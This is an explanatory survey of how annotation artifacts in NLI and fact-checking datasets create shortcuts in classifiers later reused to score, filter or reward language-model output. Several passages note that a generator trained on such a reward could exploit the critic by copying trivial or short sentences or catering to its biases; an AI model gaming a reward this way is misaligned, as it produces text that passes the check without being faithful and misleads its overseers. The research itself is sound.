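# Annotation Artifacts and Shortcut Learning in Classifiers Reused as Text Critics

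## Text classifiers, their reuse as critics, and what a shortcut is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or favourable or unfavourable review. Developers make one by collecting examples that people have labelled and adjusting a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Labelled examples are expensive, so developers often reuse a classifier for a task its training data was not designed for. One common reuse is scoring text that a language model wrote. A learned model used this way is called a *critic*, and the language model whose text it scores is called the *generator*.

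Labelled datasets tend to contain regularities unrelated to the task, such as a word that appears mostly under one label, and a classifier can reach high accuracy by relying on them. When the same classifier is reused to score machine-written text, its scores may reflect these regularities instead of the quality its users care about.

### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence about this risk comes from classifiers for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, released 570,152 labelled pairs under the name SNLI. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that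 might be true and one definitely false. The instructions included this example:

- Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
- Entailment: There are animals outdoors.
- Neutral: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
- Contradiction: The pets are sitting on a couch.

The standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof. It also depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues point out that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only under that assumption. They settled the matter by tying each pair to a single photograph. A successor dataset, MultiNLI, applied much the same procedure to text from many genres.

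An NLI classifier takes the two texts together and computes one number per label. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total, so raw values of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the label that the annotators gave. The network can use any feature of the texts that helps, whether or not it bears on their meaning. Anyone can download one such classifier, Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large*, from the company's model-sharing site. According to its model card, it was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI and returns three scores for any pair of sentences.

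### Why an entailment probability looks like a measure of support

Language models that write summaries often add statements that the source does not support. Checking for this by hand is slow, and NLI classifiers seem to offer a ready-made alternative, with the source as the premise, the summary as the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment as the score. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) argues for this approach on the grounds that a faithful summary must, by definition, follow from its document. Large labelled NLI datasets already exist, earlier work had found that NLI classifiers detect inconsistent summaries well, and the method needs no reference summaries.

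Classifiers that go by other names often do the same job. *HalluGuard* (2025), a small model that checks claims against documents, labels each claim "grounded" or "hallucinated". The "hallucinated" label combines two of the NLI labels, covering both claims that contradict the document and claims that can't be verified from it.

For summaries of several sentences, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization*, spell the score out. Let N(s, y) be the probability that source sentence s entails summary sentence y. Each of the n summary sentences gets the highest value that any source sentence gives it, and the score is the average:

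score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₛ N(s, yᵢ)

A single supporting sentence in the source is enough under this formula, but a summary sentence that fairly combines two source sentences may get too little credit.

The two tasks also differ more than the definition suggests. NLI classifiers mostly train on pairs of single sentences, while a summary's source is a whole document. Fabbri and colleagues tested classifiers on 377 cases, collected by Falke and colleagues in 2019, in which the classifier should score a faithful summary sentence above an unfaithful one. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI did so in 89.8% of cases when the premise was one source sentence, and in 78.6% when it was the entire article. Entailment also doesn't measure usefulness. A summary that copies one trivial sentence from the source follows from it, and Roit and colleagues warn that a generator rewarded for entailment alone could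 begin to copy in this way or to convey very little.

### Four uses of a critic

People use critics in four ways, which differ in how strongly the score shapes the text that comes out.

The mildest reuse is as a *metric*, where the critic scores the generator's text without changing it. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three commercial language models write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for three audiences, then used Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-small* to score each sentence by the probability that the trial record entails it. The classifier's tags name SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model trained partly on photo captions scored summaries of cancer trials. A metric still influences what people build. Williams also tested a version that gave the generators related medical literature, and the evidence that it was more faithful included a 0.0125 rise in mean entailment probability.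 A slight change in style could produce a difference that small if the classifier happens to give that style higher scores.

A *filter* discards texts that score below a threshold. The remaining texts are unchanged, but the collection shifts towards texts the critic scores highly, and it is often used to train another model. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) generated 50,000 worked answers to medical questions and kept 38,000. Each answer they kept had to be correct and technically well formed, and its evidence statements needed a mean entailment score above 0.65. General language models with a grading prompt are also used as filters. For example, *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, by default rejects any generated answer whose grounding score is below 0.7.

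A *re-ranker* picks the best-scoring text from several candidates. The critic then determines what the reader gets, but only from among texts the generator would have produced anyway. The 2019 cases from Falke and colleagues tested NLI models in this role. The system *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) falls between re-ranking and the next use. It combines the three NLI probabilities into a weighted score that heavily penalizes contradiction, and uses that score to guide a search through alternative answers, abandoning unpromising branches.

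The strongest use is as a *reward* in reinforcement learning, which changes the generator itself so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. In an early example, *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) trained an entailment classifier on SNLI and MultiNLI. They took a human-written summary as the premise and each generated sentence as a hypothesis, and used the average entailment probability as one reward. They multiplied this reward by the generated summary's length divided by the human summary's length, because very short sentences could otherwise get misleadingly high scores.

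Chen and colleagues reuse their classifier in this way. Every claim in the generator's evidence summary must score above 0.7 against a passage that it cites; if any claim fails, the generator loses all credit for a correct answer and receives an additional penalty. They used a separate language model to grade the outcome because the generator might have learned to cater to the classifier's biases. By that model's grading, 4.7% of claims lacked a citation or had citations that did not support them, compared with 31.8% for a generator rewarded only for correct answers. Both systems could search the same material, so retrieval alone would not explain the gap. An entailment reward can evidently produce real improvement. By contrast, *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) used one checker both for part of the reward and for the reported support rate, arguing that entailment is an objective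 judgement. That defence works only if the checker really judges entailment, which is in doubt.

### Cues, artifacts and shortcuts

A *cue* is a surface feature, such as a word, a length or an amount of copying, that correlates with a label in some dataset without making the label true. Negation is the usual example. The word "not" appears often in hypotheses that contradict their premises, but many hypotheses containing "not" follow from their premises.

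Some cues come from how people made the dataset. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave the name *annotation artifacts* to patterns that arise when the framing of a task affects what crowd workers write. Here the term also covers cues that come from how examples were selected or labelled. Other cues have natural causes. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass appears with the label "cow" in unstaged photographs.

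Cues and artifacts are found in data, while a *shortcut* is a rule based on a cue that a trained model uses in place of the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. An image classifier that fails to recognize a cow on a beach has probably learned a shortcut. A dataset can be full of cues that a particular classifier never came to depend on, so finding a cue does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut.

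### Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. High accuracy shows that the classifier has done more than memorise its training examples, but not which rule it follows, because a random split leaves the same cues in both the training and test data.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since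 the moons were smaller. More pictures from the same source could not have separated the rules based on shape, location and pixel count, because all three give the right answer on those pictures.

More careful annotation does not help either. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption within a single part of SNLI and had four more people judge every test pair. But people wrote the hypotheses in every part from the same instructions, and the additional judges could only check whether the labels were correct, which they mostly were. As Gururangan and colleagues observe, artifacts skew the mix of examples without making any single example wrong.

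Most real cues are imperfect, so a test set will contain some cases that go against them, but there may be too few to notice. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MultiNLI's training data for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and does not in 261, so a rule that always predicts entailment is right 89% of the time on them. They then built a test set with many pairs on which this rule and two narrower versions of it fail, such as the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Four models that scored high on MultiNLI's own test set mostly scored below 10% on those pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

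The results of Fabbri and colleagues are a more direct warning about critics. Two of their classifiers, RoBERTa and BART, were almost level on MultiNLI, at 90.2% and 89.9%. On the 377 summary cases, again with single source sentences as premises, RoBERTa ranked the faithful sentence first 89.8% of the time and BART 71.9%. Someone choosing between the two on held-out accuracy would not have seen this difference, though the comparison does not establish that a shortcut caused it.

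### A two-part test for critics

A definition from Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, carries the idea over from classifiers to critics. Let F(x, y) be the score that a metric gives to output y for input x, H(x, y) the human judgement and S(x, y) some simple feature of the text. There are two collections of examples: p_eval, on which people ordinarily validate metrics, and p_test, a carefully constructed collection in which S no longer goes with H. The metric is spuriously correlated with S if

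1. F agrees closely with H on p_eval but not on p_test, and
2. F still follows S on p_test.

They illustrate the problem with a metric for dialogue replies. If the validation data consist of professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, a simple grammar checker will agree with human judges almost perfectly. A suitable p_test might contain only grammatical replies and slightly garbled ones, with equally many good answers in each group. The checker would still rank replies by grammar, so its agreement with human judges would disappear.

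A metric might meet the first condition simply because the new examples use unfamiliar vocabulary, so the second is needed to tie the failure to a particular feature. Even then, the test measures only correlation, and F may correlate with S only because both correlate with some third feature. Durmus and colleagues applied this reasoning to metrics in use and found several that correlated more strongly with copying or length than with human judgement.

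The test also requires us to name S beforehand, since we can't build p_test without knowing which feature to separate from quality. The critic's training data are the obvious place to look for candidates. The central question is therefore whether we can predict what a generator will exploit from a list of the cues in those data.

Pasunuru and Bansal's length correction suggests why known cues in a classifier's training data might predict what a generator will exploit when the classifier scores its output. Short hypotheses in SNLI are entailments more often than expected by chance, and their reward overrated short sentences. But a short sentence also claims less, so it is more likely to actually follow from its source, which makes it hard to say how much of the inflated score came from the annotators' habits. The prediction could also fail if the classifier never learned the cue, if the generator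 can't easily produce it, or if optimisation leads the generator to text so unlike the training data that no list of cues covers it.

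## How annotation puts cues into the training data

To list the cues in a critic's training data, we have to look at how people made the data. SNLI is the best-documented case, and researchers have linked many of its cues to its writers' habits.

### From one caption to three hypotheses

To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. For each caption they were shown, workers wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one true, one possibly true and one false. A linked help page gave advice on length but set no minimum, and it warned against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had done. Workers wrote an average of about 228 hypotheses each, so they had reason to reuse a quick way of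 writing false ones.

The safest way to write the true sentence is to claim less than the caption does. In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and the worker wrote "There are at least three people on a loading dock." Workers also replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", "beach" with "outdoors", exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and men and women with "person" or "human". These generic words became cues for entailment.

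The possibly true sentence has to add something the caption leaves open. The same worker added a purpose, writing that the woman was selling sticks "to help provide for her family". Other workers added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" or superlatives such as "favorite". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the same habit in phrases such as "going to" and "waiting for". Not all of this is an artifact. A caption seldom settles what someone intends, so sentences about intentions would often be neutral whoever wrote them.

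The quickest way for workers to write a false sentence was to negate the caption. For example, they wrote that a woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks" and, for a caption about a boy in a large pool, "Nobody is in a pool". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that in SNLI the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. Workers could also name something incompatible with the scene. Sleeping rules out almost any activity, and "naked" contradicts any description of clothes. "Cat" is also a contradiction cue, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

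Some cues look like stock phrases that one or a few workers reused. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the training hypotheses for short phrases that appear mostly with one label. "Tall human", which few people would write spontaneously, occurs in at least 500 SNLI hypotheses, 99.7% of which are labeled neutral.

MultiNLI took its premises from nine sources instead of the photo captions used in SNLI, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024), so comparing the two datasets helps separate the effects of the photographs from those of the writing task. The strongest entailment phrase that Liu and colleagues list for MultiNLI goes with its label 71.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% in SNLI. Negation, however, is almost as strong a cue in MultiNLI as in SNLI, and 92.4% of MultiNLI hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions. Negation is also constant in the news or medical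 text that a critic might score, where the vocabulary of dog photographs is rare.

### The example in the instructions

Every SNLI worker saw the worked example about the two dogs. Its true sentence, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the strongest entailment cues and leaves out the number of dogs. Its neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and its false sentence puts the dogs on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers. Consistent with this, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, examined about a quarter of SNLI's hypotheses and found "couch" 477 times, 81% of them in contradictions.

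The match might still be a coincidence, because whoever wrote the instructions may have chosen typical sentences. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked at 14 other datasets, mostly for question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant word pattern, as did about 60% of the collected items. They also had ten participants write questions with and without examples in the instructions, for two tasks, about the duration of events and about who or what a text refers to. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the instructions included examples and in 38% when they did not. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. The sample was small, and nobody has run the same comparison for SNLI, but the results suggest that examples amplify a pattern. Some of the pattern still comes from the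 task, since "how long" was common even without examples.

### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, class) = ln [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 300,000 hypotheses in three equal classes, and a word occurs in 3,000 of them: 2,700 contradictions, 150 entailments and 150 neutral sentences. If the word were unrelated to the label, we would expect it in 1,000 hypotheses from each class. It appears in 2.7 times that many contradictions, so its PMI with that class is ln 2.7, or about 0.99. Its PMI with each of the other classes is ln 0.15, or about −1.90.

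A word that occurs in only 30 hypotheses, 27 of them contradictions, has the same PMI. This imbalance is unlikely to be chance, but one worker with a fixed habit could produce it, and a cue found in only 30 of 300,000 hypotheses can help a classifier very little. A word that occurs once has an even higher PMI, ln 3 or 1.10, for whichever class it happens to be in. Ranking words by unsmoothed PMI would therefore put many rare words at the top. To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to each word's count in each class. If a word occurs n times, c of them in the class, and the classes are equal in size, the smoothed PMI is ln [3(c + 100) / (n + 300)].

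| Contradictions among the word's occurrences | PMI | PMI after adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 of 3,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 1 of 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The common word keeps nearly all of its score, while the scores of the rare words drop to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by ignoring any pattern that occurred fewer than 50 times.

Even the strongest cue words are fairly rare in SNLI, because workers had many different habits, but together they cover a lot of the data. Liu and colleagues searched for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them, and removed every training pair with a pattern that pointed to one label more than 80% of the time. This removed almost a third of SNLI. Such wide coverage helps explain why a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis can label about two thirds of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

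### Length and overlap

The same habits affect sentence length, since cutting a caption down produces a short entailment and adding a purpose produces a longer neutral hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones have at most 7. Half of all hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments, compared with a third if length made no difference. Length is a much weaker cue than the word "nobody", but it is available in every hypothesis. The length differences are smaller in MultiNLI.

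Many workers apparently wrote true sentences by deleting words from the caption. If word order is ignored, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the classes were equal in size, about 96% of the hypotheses that add no new word would be entailments. These hypotheses make up only about 3% of the data, so a model that always labeled them as entailments would lose almost no accuracy on a normal test set. MultiNLI has a similar skew, which McCoy and colleagues exploited in their test.

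### Correct labels in a skewed sample

These cues can appear even when every label is correct, as could be the case for all 2,700 contradictions in the PMI example. They arise because some kinds of pairs are too rare. For example, "The man has no hat" follows from a caption about a bareheaded man, and if the dataset had plenty of pairs like this one, "no" would no longer predict contradiction. Workers seldom wrote such pairs because an easier true sentence was usually available.

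Rechecking the labels can't supply the missing pairs. Bowman and colleagues had other workers judge roughly 57,000 SNLI pairs, and the majority agreed with the original writer's label 91.2% of the time, but the dataset still has cues.

### Negatives made by automatic corruption

Critics can also acquire cues from data that nobody wrote or labelled by hand. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a critic called FactCC on 1,003,355 examples that a program had made from news articles, as follows:

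1. Pick a sentence from an article and label it consistent with the article.
2. Translate it into another language and back, and label the resulting paraphrase consistent too.
3. Damage a consistent sentence by swapping a name or number for another from the article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing a negation. Label the result inconsistent.
4. Duplicate or delete random words in sentences of both kinds, so that the critic learns to tolerate clumsy text.

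Slightly more than half of the examples, 50.2%, were inconsistent.

This procedure doesn't involve tired workers, but it can produce the same negation cue they do. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences already contain "not". Step 3 adds "not" to the other 90 and removes it from the 10. Among the originals and their negated versions, 100 sentences now contain "not", and 90 of those are labelled inconsistent. Swaps can leave traces too. One swap produced "Charlton coach Bordeaux", and another changed "his estranged wife" to "your estranged wife" in the middle of a news report. A reader could guess that something was wrong with either sentence without reading the article.

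Copying also becomes a cue. Apart from the random noise, a sentence that matches the article word for word is always labelled consistent. The label is right, but the data contain no faithful sentences that combine information from several parts of the article, as good summaries often do. Durmus and colleagues later found that FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with density, which measures the length of the copied stretches in a summary, and only 0.36 with human judgements. The way the training data were made is a plausible reason for this, though the correlation alone can't establish it.

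On 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summaries, FactCC had a class-balanced accuracy of 74%, while the same kind of model trained on MultiNLI got 52%, about as good as guessing. But most of those summaries stayed close to their articles. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) examined freer summaries from a model trained on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. About 60% of the errors in them introduced something that was not in the article. FactCC's swaps take every replacement from the article, so they can't produce errors like these.

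More realistic negatives may bring cues of their own. *CLIFF* (2021) describes several methods, including one that blanks out part of a human-written summary and has a language model fill the gap. In one example, an owl found emaciated in Flintshire becomes an owl found dead in London. If a critic's developers made all their negatives this way and took all their positives from journalists, the style of machine-written text would become a cue for "inconsistent", which is a problem because the critic is meant to score machine-written text.

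### Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction

Random labelling mistakes mostly add noise, but mistakes that favour one kind of text create a cue. Methods that corrupt human-written summaries to make negative examples usually treat the originals as correct. In XSum, the "summary" is the article's first sentence, which often contains details the rest of the article lacks. Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of these summaries are noisy or unsupported. A critic trained on them as positive examples would learn to accept unsupported detail when it reads like the opening of a BBC story.

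NLI data have a milder version of this problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) checked 100 SNLI pairs per label by hand. They agreed with 96% of the contradiction labels and 95% of the neutral ones, but only 87% of the entailment labels. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the premise describes a bare-chested man, the hypothesis says that he has no chest hair, and the label is entailment. He may well have chest hair, so "neutral" would be better. For a critic that measures support by entailment probability, labeling neutral pairs as entailment is worse than the reverse, because it trains the critic to accept plausible additions.

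### The choice of what to annotate

Cues can also come from the choice of items, before anyone labels them. Gururangan and colleagues mention a benchmark for judging whether one relation between two things implies another. Its candidate implications came from DIRT, a program that proposes an implication when two phrases occur in similar contexts. Other researchers later found that the benchmark was strongly biased toward methods that work in the same way.

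Leaving items out of the annotated data can matter just as much. When Kryściński and colleagues labelled real summaries for tuning and testing FactCC, they skipped any sentence that was too garbled to read. This was reasonable for their purpose, but their test results don't show how FactCC scores garbled text, which a generator in training may well produce.

### Hypotheses written by language models

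Developers increasingly have language models write training data, which is faster and cheaper than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. The models' hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions, so the models had not simply memorised SNLI. But their hypotheses had much the same patterns, with generic nouns in entailments, added feelings and purposes in neutral sentences, and negation or incompatible activities in contradictions.

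The model-written datasets were also far more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. In a human sample of the same size, the most frequent word that pointed strongly to contradiction was "sleeping", which occurred 1,747 times, while GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times. The two words have similar PMI without smoothing (0.92 for "sleeping" and 1.02 for "swimming"), so PMI alone would not show this difference. With cues this common, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

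The worked example had a clearer effect on the models than on the workers. Its true sentence begins with "There", and 99% of the 16,707 Mistral hypotheses with that word were entailments, although "There" was not a strong cue in the human data. Proebsting and Poliak also note that each model saw one caption at a time, so it could not follow the advice against reusing sentences. A person writing many sentences about similar captions would have noticed the repetition.

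Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt with three models from 2023 and kept everything the models wrote. Newer models may repeat themselves less, and many developers filter generated data before using it. Wrong labels were also more concentrated than in SNLI. They agreed with 84% of GPT-4's entailment labels, 73% of Llama 2's and 70% of Mistral's, but with at least 90% of each model's neutral and contradiction labels.

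## Partial-input baselines: predicting the label with part of the input missing

Pointwise mutual information measures one word at a time. To measure how well all the cues in a dataset together predict the label, researchers remove a part of the input that the task requires and train a classifier on the rest. This classifier is called a *partial-input baseline*. In NLI they usually remove the premise, which makes it a *hypothesis-only* baseline. Nobody can judge whether "A man is sleeping" follows from a premise they haven't read, so a model that does better than guessing must be using cues or general knowledge.

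### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, divide the test into four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

A partial-input model's accuracy means little unless we compare it with the majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label. This baseline is right about a third of the time on SNLI, where the three labels are almost equally common, but 85% of the time on a dataset called ADD-1. An accuracy of 67% would therefore be strong on SNLI but poor on ADD-1.

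Which part of the input to keep depends on how people made the data. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every caption, so the caption alone provides almost no information about the label, and any leak has to be in the hypothesis.

Gururangan and colleagues ran the test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set drawn from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one drawn from other genres, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. The cues were almost as useful in unfamiliar genres, presumably because the workers had the same writing task in all of them.

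### What each kind of model can detect

A model that only counts words can detect vocabulary cues such as "nobody", but it misses anything that depends on sentence structure. A fine-tuned transformer such as BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of text, can also use word order, grammar and facts about the world.

On SNLI, a transformer predicts the label from the hypothesis alone only modestly better than a simpler classifier does. Proebsting and Poliak got 64% with naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that used single words, and 72% with BERT. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did no better with a larger transformer, RoBERTa-large, which got 71.6%. Because the gap between naive Bayes and the transformers is small, most of what an SNLI hypothesis reveals about the label is in its individual words, and a list of those words would describe the leak fairly well.

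Cues can also remain when the vocabulary changes completely. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual transformer on MultiNLI's English hypotheses and tested it on human translations into 14 other languages. It got 55.0% right, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the majority class. The model had apparently learned aspects of meaning that translation preserves, such as whether a hypothesis denies something.

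### Usable information

Accuracy does not show how a cue is spread over the data. For example, two datasets might each have three equally common labels. In dataset A, half of the hypotheses contain a phrase that settles the label, and the other half reveal nothing. In dataset B, every hypothesis contains a weak cue for one label, and that label is correct two thirds of the time. The best possible hypothesis-only model gets 67% on both.

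In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh and colleagues use a measure that tells these apart. It is the amount by which an input X reduces a model's uncertainty about the label Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the family of models we allow, such as all models we could get by fine-tuning BERT. H_V(Y | X) is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best model in the family assigns to the correct label after seeing X. H_V(Y) is the same average for a model that sees no input, which for three equally common classes is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the wrong labels in dataset B are equally likely, its hypotheses carry 0.33 bits of usable information, while those in dataset A carry 0.79. A version for single examples would show which hypotheses in dataset A reveal the label.

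The difference matters for critics because people use the probability itself as a score. A phrase that determines the label can push the score close to 0 or 1, while a weak cue moves it only slightly. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that accuracy on SNLI only loosely tracks usable information. Estimates of usable information still depend on the model family and may be unreliable on small datasets.

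### Written, judged and recast hypotheses

If the cues come from people writing hypotheses on request, they should be weaker in datasets where nobody did. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets of three kinds in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Workers wrote the hypotheses for two. For another five, the hypotheses came mostly from rules, exam answers or existing captions, and people only judged the pairs. Programs converted, or "recast", the remaining three from datasets for other tasks.

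| Dataset | Origin of hypotheses | Labelled pairs | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Majority class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | written | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
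| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

SNLI shows by far the largest gain, and on three of the five judged datasets the model did no better than the majority class. This fits the idea that the writing causes the cues, though Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. Dataset size fits the results even better, since the four datasets without a gain are the four smallest of the ten. A model needs examples to learn a cue, so a small dataset may look clean because the baseline had too little to learn from. Saxon and colleagues later beat the majority class on SICK by 4 points with RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on far more text.

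Grammatical errors, as well as give-away words, contribute to the gains on the recast datasets. To make negative examples for FN+, its developers replaced a word with one that people had judged not to be a paraphrase, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of 50 that the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. A critic trained on such data might reward text for being fluent rather than for being supported.

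SPR's hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, for example that they were sentient. The hypothesis-only model could guess that experts are sentient and a campaign is not, and it beat the best published result for any model, which was 80.6%. This knowledge is accurate, so it isn't obviously an artifact. A critic that relied on it would still be flawed, because it would score a plausible claim well whether or not the source supported it.

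Saxon and colleagues found that datasets built to reduce such leaks still had them. ANLI's collection procedure used a model to make the examples harder, but a hypothesis-only model still beat the majority class by 14.7 points. The margin was 29.8 points on a "debiased" version of SNLI with newly generated pairs, compared with 37.8 on the original. The best result came from a dataset in which people had edited existing pairs to change their labels. The margin there was 5.1 points with the hypothesis alone but 8.0 with the premise alone, so editing both texts had created a small leak in the premises.

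### Model-written hypotheses

A simple baseline is enough to get near-perfect hypothesis-only scores on NLI data from language models. Naive Bayes, which uses only single words, reached 92% on GPT-4's hypotheses, and Proebsting and Poliak found that a few dozen words were enough for most of that accuracy.

They also trained hypothesis-only models on one dataset and tested them on another. The BERT version gave these accuracies, in percent:

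| Trained on | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The model trained on human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on other human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses evidently contained many of the same cues as the workers', and more consistently. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, probably because a classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses learns a few phrases that are common there but rare in human writing.

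This is direct evidence that cues from human annotation can recur in machine-written text. But GPT-4 was following SNLI's instructions, which ask for one sentence per label. A language model writing a summary is not told to write a contradiction, so the same cues may be much rarer in summaries, and those that occur may not go with the same label.

### Claims without evidence

Fact-verification classifiers decide whether evidence supports a claim, which is close to what many critics do. For the best-known fact-verification dataset, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), people produced 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

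Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT to classify claims without seeing the evidence. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the majority class, and came within about 8 points of NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence. As with contradictions in SNLI, the strongest cues for "refuted" were negative phrases such as "did not".

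BERT's training text includes Wikipedia, so its accuracy might have come from facts it learned there. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained another claim-only network twice, once starting from word vectors that encode how words occur in ordinary text and once from random vectors, which contain no knowledge. The first version reached 57.3% and the second 54.1%. World knowledge of this kind accounts for only a small part of the leak, although word vectors hold less of it than BERT does.

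*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports the comparison for a stronger model, RoBERTa, which got 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. On two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better with the claims alone than with the text paired with them, which the paper notes is not really evidence. A developer who trained a critic on either of these two datasets would have no reason to expect it to compare a claim with a source.

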